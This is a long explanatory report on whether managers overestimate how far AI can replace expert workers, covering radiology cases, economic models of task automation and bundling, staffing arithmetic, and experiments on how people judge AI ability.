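# Do managers overestimate how far AI can replace experts? The evidence and the record of past attempts

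## What it means to overestimate AI as a replacement for experts

A manager overestimates AI as a replacement for experts when they believe it can do more of a skilled professional's job, by a given date and at acceptable quality and cost, than it turns out to be able to do. Hospitals, law firms, banks and public agencies all have to decide whether to let a machine take over work that people with long training now do. Researchers have studied the subject using economic theory, experiments, employment records, surveys of managers and tests of AI on professional work, and they disagree about whether managers often overestimate AI.

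The most discussed case is radiology, where doctors interpret X-rays, mammograms and other scans. Rising demand for imaging has made radiologists expensive. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the physician who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel of hospital chiefs, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided that hospitals challenged the regulators. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace...* reports that he envisioned AI reading breast scans first and radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, told the same audience that its AI is "actually better than human beings" at finding breast cancer. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading would immediately kill and injure patients. Both Katz and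 Suhail have a stake in the answer, because it affects Katz's budget and Suhail's profession.

### Five assumptions behind a decision to substitute

A hospital administrator might hear that an AI system reads scans as well as a specialist and conclude that the hospital needs fewer specialists. That conclusion rests on five assumptions: the system reads scans that well in a test, it does so in this hospital, reading scans is most of a specialist's job, checking and correcting the output costs less than the salaries saved, and the amount of work stays the same.

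As evidence of accuracy, Lubarsky said that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because few of the women screened have cancer. If 5 in every 1,000 do, declaring every scan clear would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. At that rate, Lubarsky's system catches about 47 of those 50 cancers. His figure also leaves out false alarms, all of which a radiologist would have to review under Katz's plan.

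There is less reason to doubt AI's raw ability in December 2026 than there was in 2023, when chatbots wrote fluent text but often got the facts wrong. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that the model turned a small USB keyboard into a console with six working games on the first attempt. When told to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that he says would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He rates the model as "almost" equal to most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. The remaining gaps are in taste and judgment, and are harder to pin down than the old factual errors. For example, the model's first version of a literature course was accurate but dull, and the model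 did not detect the dullness.

A hospital, however, has its own scanners, patients and software. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest scan with a suspected lung nodule. One AI tool writes its findings into the image archive, another posts a risk score to a separate worklist, a third needs its own login, and each defines "urgent" differently. Even if every tool were as accurate as it was in testing, the radiologist would still lose time moving between them.

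Reading scans is also only part of what most radiologists do. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a radiologist who classifies images and consults with other physicians. A machine that read images perfectly would still leave the consultations to the radiologist. Mollick makes the more general point that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

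Checking an AI's output also takes experts' time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can in some ways slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every detection and decide which are real. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), handing a task to AI lowers an organisation's costs exactly when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is below the person's. The AI's cost includes running it, a share of its development cost (which shrinks the more often the organisation uses it), and a charge for the risks of unreliable output, regulatory breaches and damaged reputation. The person's cost includes pay and the risks of mistakes, absence and resignation. A low-priced system can therefore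 be the more expensive choice where one missed cancer is very costly, and a high-priced one can pay for itself in a chain of clinics that runs it millions of times.

The amount of work can also change. If scans become cheaper or quicker, doctors may order more of them. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) notes that the number of radiologists in the United States grew after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton forecast in 2016 that AI would soon replace them.

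A hypothetical example shows how a saving in staff can shrink. Suppose a department has 20 radiologists who spend 60 per cent of their hours reading scans. A tool that halves reading time frees 30 per cent of all hours, or six posts. If checking the tool's output and dealing with its false alarms takes up 10 per cent of the original hours, the saving falls to four posts. If the department's workload then grows by a quarter, it needs all 20 radiologists again, even though the tool still does what its maker promised.

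Sometimes the assumptions hold well enough. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 health-check centres. By its own figures, iKang introduced AI first reads and cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year and missing fewer diagnoses. Each remaining radiologist reads 50,000 images a year instead of 20,000. The company estimates that AI cut reading time by about half, which would account for a reduction to about 200 radiologists. The rest of the cut must have come from other changes. iKang pooled its branches' work in 16 regional centres, kept mainly its more experienced readers and paid them bonuses for extra volume. A human still reads every scan in full. The setting was also favourable. Reading was nearly the radiologists' whole job, because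 a general physician put the images together with the patient's other results. Most customers came through employers who buy yearly check-ups, which presumably kept the number of scans steady.

### Terms

Several words in this debate have loose everyday meanings and need tighter ones:

- A *decision-maker* is the manager, executive or administrator who decides on staffing, as distinct from the professional who does the work. Katz is a decision-maker; the radiologists in his hospitals are not.
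- *Expert labour* is work that needs long training or experience and that untrained people cannot do to an acceptable standard, such as interpreting a mammogram.
- A *task* is one identifiable piece of work within a job, such as drafting a contract clause.
- A *job* is the whole set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A lawyer's job includes drafting clauses, advising clients and negotiating.
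- *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that, in the judgement of those who rate them, AI can do or speed up. If that is true of 12 of an accountant's 20 tasks, the exposure is 60 per cent.
- *Substitution* means that AI does work in place of a person, so that the same output takes fewer hours of that person's labour. Software that posts invoices substitutes for part of a bookkeeper's day.
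- A *complement* is an input that makes another more valuable. AI complements a lawyer when faster document review leaves time for better strategy, and clients pay more for the strategy.

The definition of expert labour leaves out the economic side of expertise. David Autor and Neil Thompson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point out that expertise earns a premium only if it is scarce and serves a goal with market value. In *Expertise* (2026), they compare median earnings in the United States for crossing guards, at $36,370 a year, and air traffic controllers, at $137,380. Both keep traffic from colliding, but few people can do an air traffic controller's job. So AI can lower the value of an expert's skill without doing the whole job, if it lets many more people do the scarce part.

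Exposure causes the most confusion, because readers take it for a forecast of job losses. The best-known scores date from 2023, when a team led by OpenAI researchers counted a task as exposed if a language-model tool would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By that measure, about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half. An exposed task can still need a worker for up to half the original time. The scores also depend on who or what does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication in which three newer AI models applied the same rules and their average scores differed 3.6-fold. Banerjee and colleagues list three further steps between exposure and a lost job: adoption of the technology, reassignment of the task and a change in employment. *What Jobs Can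 AI Learn?* (2026) similarly cautions about its own index that the effect on employment depends on the share of tasks affected, whether the wages saved cover the cost of the system, and how much demand grows when the output gets cheaper.

### Four kinds of error

Nobody can check the belief that "AI will replace radiologists" because it sets no date or standard. In December 2026, a hospital administrator might believe that by the end of 2027 a certain system will do the first read of every mammogram at the hospital, miss no more cancers than the radiologists do, and free a third of their posts while saving money overall. A trial at the end of 2027 can show whether the administrator was right. If the system falls short, the administrator overestimated it, possibly in more than one of four ways.

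In an error of capability, the system does the task worse than the administrator expected, whether in tests or on the hospital's own patients. In an error of scope, the system reads scans well, but reading scans fills less of a radiologist's week than the administrator supposed. In an error of cost, the system does the work, but the expense of installing it, checking it and paying for its mistakes uses up the savings. In an error of timing, the forecast comes true, but later than the administrator expected.

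Errors of timing, capability and scope have different remedies. Waiting corrects an error of timing. A better model corrects an error of capability but does little about an error of scope, since the consultations and meetings remain. Capability errors should probably become rarer as models improve, but there is no similar reason to expect managers to become better informed about what their specialists do all week.

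Misjudging the volume of work is separate from these four errors. An administrator who cuts posts just before demand for scans surges has misjudged demand but may have judged the AI correctly. The hospital is short of radiologists either way, so outsiders can't easily tell the two mistakes apart. Managers can also make each of the four errors in the opposite direction, such as by underestimating what a system does or how soon it will do it.

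### Why a layoff does not reveal a belief

What managers do and announce is not a reliable guide to what they believe. Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, said while cutting 4,000 jobs in February 2026 that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more. He may well believe this, but The Irish Times (2026) quotes experts who say that companies have strong incentives to credit AI for cuts with other causes, such as poor results. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that many of the announcements are meant to "impress" investors. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics also suspects that some firms "dress up layoffs" that really correct earlier over-hiring (Fortune, 2026).

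Since March 2025 New York's labour department has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so and none ticked the box. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or employers may not have known whether the question was compulsory or what counted as automation. Companies have their own reasons for what they tell investors and regulators, so neither kind of statement is direct evidence of what managers believe.

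Even a layoff that really is due to AI may not rest on a mistake. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a model in which firms know exactly what AI can do and still automate too much for their own good, because laid-off workers spend less and this hurts every firm in the sector. Let *s* be what a firm saves by automating one task, *ℓ* the spending that the sector loses as a result, *N* the number of competing firms, and *k* how fast the difficulty of automation rises. Each firm keeps all of *s* but bears only *ℓ/N* of the loss, so it automates a share (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k* of its tasks. The share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. (Both formulas apply as long as the results lie between 0 and 1.) With AI at 30 per cent of the wage and the paper's other illustrative values, firms in a market with very many competitors automate twice the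 share that would maximise their combined profit. The model shows that firms can make heavy cuts, even ones that leave them all worse off, without overestimating AI. It cannot show that real layoffs were free of error, because its basic version assumes that AI's output is as good as a worker's.

Rehiring is sometimes a sign of error, but it can also follow from a reasonable bet. If replacing a team would save $2 million if the system works and cost $1 million if it fails and the company has to hire people back, the bet pays on average whenever the chance of success is above one in three. A manager who correctly puts the chance at 40 per cent will go ahead, with a 60 per cent chance of having to rehire.

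The absence of layoffs is no better as evidence. Katz said that he could replace many radiologists immediately, but New York's regulations held him back, so his staffing would not reveal that belief. To show that a manager overestimated AI, a researcher needs a record, made before the outcome was known, of what the manager expected and by when, and a measurement of what the system then did.

Such pairs are scarce, which is one reason it is still disputed whether managers overestimate AI. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports from a survey of executives that companies are cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do, though those expectations can't be judged wrong until the period they cover has passed. By contrast, *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) found that German tax advisers put the automatable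 share of their profession's work below an official estimate. Whether a belief overestimates AI also depends on when it is held. An executive who believed in 2023 that a model could take a request of a few lines, go through the agendas of 200 local governments and build a plausible business plan on them was overestimating AI, but the same belief was correct by November 2026.

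## What economic theory predicts when AI does part of an expert's job

When AI takes over part of a job, an employer may need fewer people, or it may get more or better work from the same people. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the second outcome, saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers might instead have less legal work to do, and firms would then need fewer lawyers. Economists have built several models of what determines the outcome, which differ mainly in how the tasks within a job depend on one another. A manager who correctly judges how well AI does each task can still misjudge how the tasks depend on one another.

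### Which tasks go to machines

Most of this work starts from the task model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) describes in full. In the model, making anything requires many tasks, and the employer gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it at the lowest cost. A lawyer who costs $100 an hour and reviews five contracts in that time costs $20 per contract. If software does equally good work for less than $20 per contract, the employer gives it the task, whether it costs $14 or $19.

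The lawyers then lose that task, which is the *displacement effect*. But cheaper contract review also raises total output, and this increases demand for the tasks that people still do, which is the *productivity effect*. For a small amount of automation, the two effects combine in the model's central formula:

*change in a group's wage = (1/λ) × (change in total output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines)*

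Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how readily the economy substitutes one task for another when prices change. The lower λ is, the more a loss of tasks reduces pay, because displaced workers crowd into their remaining tasks and drive down the price of that work.

Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines. This *reinstatement effect* enters the formula with a plus sign. Radiology, for example, became a major occupation only because of advances in imaging.

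Suppose a professional group earns a tenth of all wages and loses a tenth of its tasks to software, and λ is 0.5. If the software costs $14 for work that cost $20 when a person did it, average wages across the economry rise by about 0.3 per cent. If it costs $19, they rise by 0.05 per cent. The group's own pay falls by about 18 per cent in both cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $19 kind "so-so" automation, because it is good enough to displace workers but saves little. In this simple version of the model, displaced people cannot move into other groups' work. When they can, part of the loss spreads to the workers they compete with.

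So-so automation also leaves managers little room for error. If checking the software's work costs $2 per contract, the $14 software still saves $4, but the $19 software loses $1.

To test the model, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by traits such as education, age and sex, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2 per cent. An extra 10 per cent of new tasks was associated with 8.5 per cent higher relative wages and 26 per cent more hours. These results support the model's mechanism, but they come from robots and older software, so they are a weak guide to how much AI will displace professionals.

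The theory's predictions depend mostly on the assumption that tasks are separable, meaning that a machine can take over one task without changing how well people do the others. If that is true, machines replace people task by task, wherever the machine is cheaper, and the occupation shrinks unless growing demand or new tasks offset the loss. People who read an exposure score as a forecast of job losses also assume that tasks are separable, but they usually leave out demand and new tasks.

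### Whether AI takes the easy tasks or the hard ones

In the basic formula, automating a tenth of a job's tasks has the same effect whether they are the easiest or the hardest. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that pay can rise or fall depending on which tasks are automated. Gans illustrates their theory with an accounting clerk. Software takes over the routine bookkeeping, and the clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and talks to clients. Fewer people can do that job well, so the clerks who can may earn more, even though employers need fewer clerks in total. If technology instead takes over the most demanding part of a job, such as a difficult diagnosis, many more people can do the rest, so pay falls and employment may rise.

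For a hospital or a law firm, the second case is a realistic way to replace experts. The employer still pays someone, but that person has less training and relies on the software for the part that used to need an expert. The employer may save a lot of money without reducing its headcount.

The theory depends on being able to rank workers by expertise. According to *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025), more expert workers in Autor and Thompson's model can compete for the jobs of less expert ones, but not the other way round. Real workers are often harder to rank. One lawyer may be excellent with documents and poor with clients, while a colleague is the reverse. If AI takes over the document work, the first lawyer loses and the second gains, although both have the same job title and the same exposure score.

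Freund and Mann estimated how such skills are spread across American workers and projected what language models would do to their pay. In the most exposed office jobs, people who specialise in processing information would leave and earn less, while those who are better at coordination or dealing with customers would stay and earn more. The largest gains would go to newcomers who had stayed out because they were bad at the tasks AI now does. The projections hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they leave out any fall in what customers will pay.

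Economists also disagree about the effect of automating the easy tasks. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which the most expert task in a job sets its wage, so removing routine work doesn't raise pay by itself, but removing the hardest task lowers it. Lund and colleagues describe an analysis of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, in which automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses only when it lowered the expertise a job required. The wage result fits Autor and Thompson's theory, but the job losses do not, because easier entry should have raised employment.

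### When one weak task spoils the result

In many expert jobs, a failure in one task ruins the rest. A brilliant legal argument is worth little if the lawyer files it after the deadline. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled such work and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the value of the output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the whole output.

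In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a job has two tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The quality of each task is the square root of the share of the day the worker spends on it, so a full day gives a quality of 1 and half a day gives 0.71. Working alone, the worker does best by splitting the day equally, which gives an output of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. If a machine does the first task with quality 0.6, the worker can spend the whole day on the second, and the output rises to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, even though the machine is worse at the first task than the worker was.

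Gans and Goldfarb derive three results from this set-up, and the same example illustrates all of them.

First, the benefit of automating one task depends on whether the others are automated. If the worker does both tasks unaided, giving the second to a machine of quality 0.8 raises output from 0.5 to 0.8. But if such a machine already does the first task, the worker spends the full day on the second, and automating that task too lowers output from 0.8 to 0.64.

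The second result is that firms may automate in jumps even when machines improve smoothly. Suppose a perfect day's output is worth $5,000, the worker costs $600 a day, and the machines are free. With machines of quality 0.8, replacing the worker altogether would save $600 but lose $800 of output, so the firm keeps the worker. At a quality of 0.87, the loss falls to about $566, so the firm replaces the worker, who goes from a full day's work to none.

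The third result is that partial automation can raise the pay of the people who remain. Suppose AI does nine of a job's ten tasks with quality 0.99 and the tenth with quality 0.6. The average quality is 0.95, but the value of the output is 0.99⁹ × 0.6, or about 0.55. The tenth task is a *bottleneck task*, which means that AI does it badly and the value of the whole output depends on it. An expert who does it with quality 0.9 raises the output from 0.55 to 0.82, a gain of 0.27. If AI did the other nine tasks with a quality of only 0.9 each, the same expert would add just 0.12, so better AI on those tasks more than doubles the value the expert adds on the tenth.

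Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements in this sense, because the indices add up the exposed tasks. In the ten-task job, a linear index would put exposure at 90 per cent, which suggests that one worker could soon do the work of ten. In the O-ring model, all ten workers might instead move to the bottleneck task and do it better.

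That conclusion assumes that extra time improves the remaining work and that customers value the improvement. There is some evidence for the first assumption from simpler work. *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2022) reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment. When part of the job was automated, they put more effort into the rest. It is less clear that the effect is large for experts. Spending ten hours instead of one on a routine tax return would hardly improve it, and a firm that frees nine hours on such work will probably cut staff. In the O-ring model, AI fully replaces the expert when it becomes good enough at the bottleneck too, or when mistakes there cost less than the expert's salary.

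### Jobs that are hard to take apart

An employer may be unable to remove a task from a job even when AI can do the task well. A *job bundle* is a set of tasks that one person does because splitting them up would be costly. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone while the person does only the other.

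In a weak bundle, the tasks are easy to separate. When AI takes over one of them, the job narrows, and the task model's displacement effect follows as long as customers do not buy much more when the price falls. In a strong bundle, the same person has to do both tasks, so AI improves that person's work without replacing them.

Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) lists three things that can hold a job's bundle of tasks together: the tasks must be coordinated, doing one teaches the worker something needed for another, or the employer can measure only the joint result. Garicano counts radiology as a strong bundle because radiologists also consult surgeons and decide hard cases. He also describes an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can complete work alone. A self-driving car is above this threshold, while cruise control is below it. The threshold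 is higher for jobs that mix many tasks or depend on relationships.

The strength of a bundle of tasks can be measured by the cost of splitting it between workers. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), an employer pays for all of a worker's skills during every hour, including hours that use only some of them. A job therefore costs its total skill requirement multiplied by its total hours. Suppose one task needs three units of skill, a second needs one, and each takes an hour. One person doing both costs (3 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 8. Two specialists cost 3 + 1 = 4, but every hour the more skilled specialist spends handing over the work adds 3. Splitting the job is cheaper unless the handover takes more than an hour and 20 minutes. Demirer and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why professors wipe their own blackboards, because finding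 and briefing someone cheaper in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saves.

AI can weaken a bundle without doing any of the tasks in it. If software keeps good enough notes that a second person can pick up a case in ten minutes, the employer can split a job that used to be inseparable. Garicano regards such unbundling as a bigger threat to workers than automation. Gans adds that a machine designed with standardised inputs and outputs tends to split a job, while one that needs its operator to know the context can widen it. He also finds that a strong bundle may protect only the senior job, while the less expert role that used to include the automated task disappears. iKang, which mainly kept its more experienced radiologists, fits this pattern.

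One weakness of this theory is that people can call a job a strong bundle after it survives or a weak one after it disappears. Garicano acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. To predict the outcome, a manager would have to measure beforehand how long it takes to hand over a case and how often the handover goes wrong. The theory predicts replacement where handovers are quick and reliable and demand grows little, or where AI can do the entire bundle alone.

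### Why AI may take over steps it does badly

The O-ring and bundle models give reasons why AI might replace fewer experts than its performance on separate tasks suggests. Demirer and colleagues describe a reason it might replace more. They divide work into small steps done in order. When AI and a person alternate steps, someone has to check AI's work after each of its steps. When AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, a person only has to check the final result.

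Suppose that AI completes each step successfully with a certain probability, and that the person has it try again until the whole chain works. The expected human time is then:

*time to check the last step ÷ (the success probabilities of all steps in the chain, multiplied together)*

Their main example has three steps. In the table, the time to check includes giving the AI its instructions.

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI on this step alone |
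|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the firm judges each step separately, it should leave the first two to a person and give only the third to AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units. Although AI fails at the second step 70 per cent of the time, the firm is still better off giving it that step because doing so avoids 25 units of work on the first.

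The order of the steps also matters. In a hypothetical example from Demirer and colleagues, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to 24.2. In a February draft, they compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's research, slides and examples form one block of preparation that AI can do in a single run. A tutor does similar tasks between rounds of diagnosing what the student has misunderstood, so AI is harder to use.

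Chaining steps may also make the benefits of AI arrive suddenly. In another of their examples, one step is easy for AI and another is hard, and a person needs 14 units of time to do both. As the quality of AI rises from 0.5 to about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, the time falls slowly to 10.3. Chaining the two steps then becomes worthwhile, and the remaining improvement to 1 cuts the time to 4. Managers who extrapolate from several years of disappointing savings could therefore underestimate AI shortly before a large gain, while those who expect savings to grow in proportion to AI's test scores could overestimate it for years beforehand.

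The researchers tested the idea using data on which work tasks people give to Anthropic's AI. They took the order of tasks from two sources, one documented by practitioners and one generated by a language model. Steps done by AI appeared next to each other far more often than expected by chance. Similar steps were more likely to be done by AI when the steps next to them were too. Where the steps exposed to AI were scattered, AI did a smaller share of the work, even when overall exposure was the same. These are correlations, but they match what the theory predicts.

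The two crucial assumptions are that the person checking the last step always notices a failure, and that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking a single step. The result for the three-step example doesn't depend much on the second assumption, because the chain still beats the 35.4 units of the step-by-step arrangement unless checking takes more than about 9 units instead of 4. Missed failures are a more serious problem because the model leaves out their consequences.

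The chaining model differs from the O-ring model mainly in assuming that a firm can recognise failures and try again. Both models multiply the chances of success at each step. If ten steps succeed together 55 per cent of the time, a firm that can recognise failures needs fewer than two attempts on average, and the extra cost is small. A firm that can't recognise them delivers bad work 45 per cent of the time. Software that has to pass a reliable set of tests is closer to the first case, while a scan with a missed cancer is closer to the second because the error may only come to light years later. The chaining model therefore predicts real replacement where AI is good at long runs of adjacent steps and a quick final check can catch its mistakes.

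### How many staff are still needed

The staffing estimate for the hypothetical department of 20 radiologists follows a general formula:

*share of staff needed = (1 − share of hours saved + share of hours added for review) × (1 + growth in caseload)*

Suppose AI saves 60 per cent of the hours that a legal department spends on each case, but reviewing the AI's work adds back 15 per cent of the original hours. Each case then takes 55 per cent as long as before. If the caseload also grows by 40 per cent, the department needs 0.55 × 1.4 = 77 per cent of its original staff. A manager who had considered only the 60 per cent saving and cut the staff to 40 per cent would have enough people for about half of the cases.

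Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Hours saved per case | Hours added for review | Growth in caseload | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 40% | 119% |
| 60% | 15% | 82% | 100% |
| 60% | 15% | 40% | 77% |
| 60% | 15% | 0% | 55% |
| 80% | 15% | 40% | 49% |
| 90% | 5% | 40% | 21% |
| 90% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

Substitution clearly succeeds in the last two rows. If the caseload grows by 40 per cent, AI must save 71 per cent of the time per case, after counting review time, for 40 per cent of the staff to handle it. If the caseload is steady, a 60 per cent saving is enough. The three-step chain in the previous example saves that much. The work takes a person 39 units of time without AI, and the chain takes 15.6 units including checking, or 40 per cent as long.

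The caseload grows partly because AI saves time. If the price of a case falls in proportion to the hours it takes, the number of staff needed depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. The department needs more staff than before if the elasticity is above 1, and fewer if it is below 1, however much time AI saves. In the 77 per cent example, the elasticity is about 0.56. It is probably lower for some expert work, such as auditing, because a company needs only one annual audit even if audits become cheap. At a public hospital where patients pay nothing, a lower cost may change demand little, but a waiting list may absorb the freed hours.

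The estimate counts every hour of work equally, whoever does it. If AI takes the easy cases, the remaining ones take longer than the old average, and the formula gives too low a number. The estimate also assumes that the employer wants the same quality as before. In the O-ring model, the employer might keep all the staff and use the saved hours to improve the work.

### Automating too much without misjudging AI

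Firms can also automate more than is good for society even when they judge AI correctly. One reason is that taxes can favor software over workers. If an employee costs $100,000 in salary plus $15,000 in payroll tax, and untaxed software that does the same work costs $110,000, the employer saves $5,000 by switching, even though the work now uses $10,000 more in resources. Tax rules that let firms write off equipment quickly have a similar effect.

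Another reason is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) call the difference a rent and show that firms target high-rent tasks for automation. Suppose a specialist earns $300,000 but could earn only $200,000 in the next-best job, and a machine can do the work for $250,000. The hospital saves $50,000 by replacing the specialist. Society loses $50,000, because it spends $250,000 on the machine and gains only $200,000 of work from the specialist's new job. For this reason, professions that restrict entry through licences and long training may be especially attractive targets, even if AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

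In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, excess automation comes from lost customer spending. They argue that the excess should be smaller when tasks are complements. Removing people then reduces a firm's own output, which gives the firm a reason to stop automating sooner.

In all these cases, the employer saves as much as it expected to from automating, at least until other firms' cuts reduce its sales. An employer that overestimated AI saves less than it expected, or saves that much only by accepting worse work.

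## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

In an experiment, researchers can record what people expect of an AI system and then measure how well it performs, which is rarely possible with real staffing decisions. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 used models that are now obsolete, so their results about AI are out of date. How people reason about AI may change more slowly, and several research groups studied it again in 2026 with somewhat newer models.

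### Generalising from a few answers

An employer who has seen AI do one task well must guess how well it will do others. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied such guesses with a trivia quiz. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a counterpart, either another person or an AI. The AI's answers came from two early language-model systems, UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, in versions about as accurate as the human counterparts. Participants who never saw the real scores estimated, on average, that other people scored 0.8 points higher than they did and that the AI scored 3 points higher.

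Other participants saw the real scores after every set. They corrected their estimates quickly at first, but after 16 sets they still rated the better AI systems about 0.6 points higher than they rated equally accurate people. They also assumed that an AI's abilities rise and fall together. When a weak AI scored lower overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, even mathematics and video games, where they had been underestimating it.

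Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, looked more closely at how people reason from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt a revision.

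They argue that a more capable model can do worse in use because people who see its successes misjudge where it will fail. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. A user has 100 questions of each type. After a few trials, the user gives the first model only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, the user gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $10, the weaker model earns $100 and the stronger one loses $800. If a wrong answer costs only 50 cents, the stronger model is the better choice because it earns $150.

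Handing a question to an AI model is worthwhile only if the chance of a right answer is above *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. When the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. When the harm is 99 times the benefit, it is 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict people's beliefs and compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight AI models. At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 99 per cent it had the worst, 0.379, but the best model scored only 0.392. Because the margin is small and no real user made these choices, the result is better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is large.

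Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people generalise about AI partly by assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent right and people got 67 per cent. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems people found hard, but participants expected it to be. As Raux told the podcast Colloquy, people therefore overestimated AI on the easier problems and underestimated it on the harder ones.

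People who think this way tend to adopt AI for everything or for nothing, because they take success at hard tasks as proof of ability at easy ones. In a second experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose between a person and the AI for two kinds of problem, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, but after 60 rounds many participants gave both kinds to the AI. The share who did so was 34 per cent when the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, and 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a nameless "black box".

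Giving the AI too much work reduced the number of right answers only slightly in this case. With ten problems of each kind, splitting the work produces an average of 14.4 right answers, giving everything to the AI produces 13.2, and giving everything to people produces 10.1.

### Repetitions with a newer model

The 2026 experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is far behind the models of December 2026. The experiments extend the earlier work to new questions and don't repeat it exactly.

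*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied decisions that have no single correct answer, such as how much risk to take with money. Participants made their own choices and then predicted, for a bonus, what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual participants also expected the AI to share their own preferences. Participants with more experience of AI were no better at predicting its choices.

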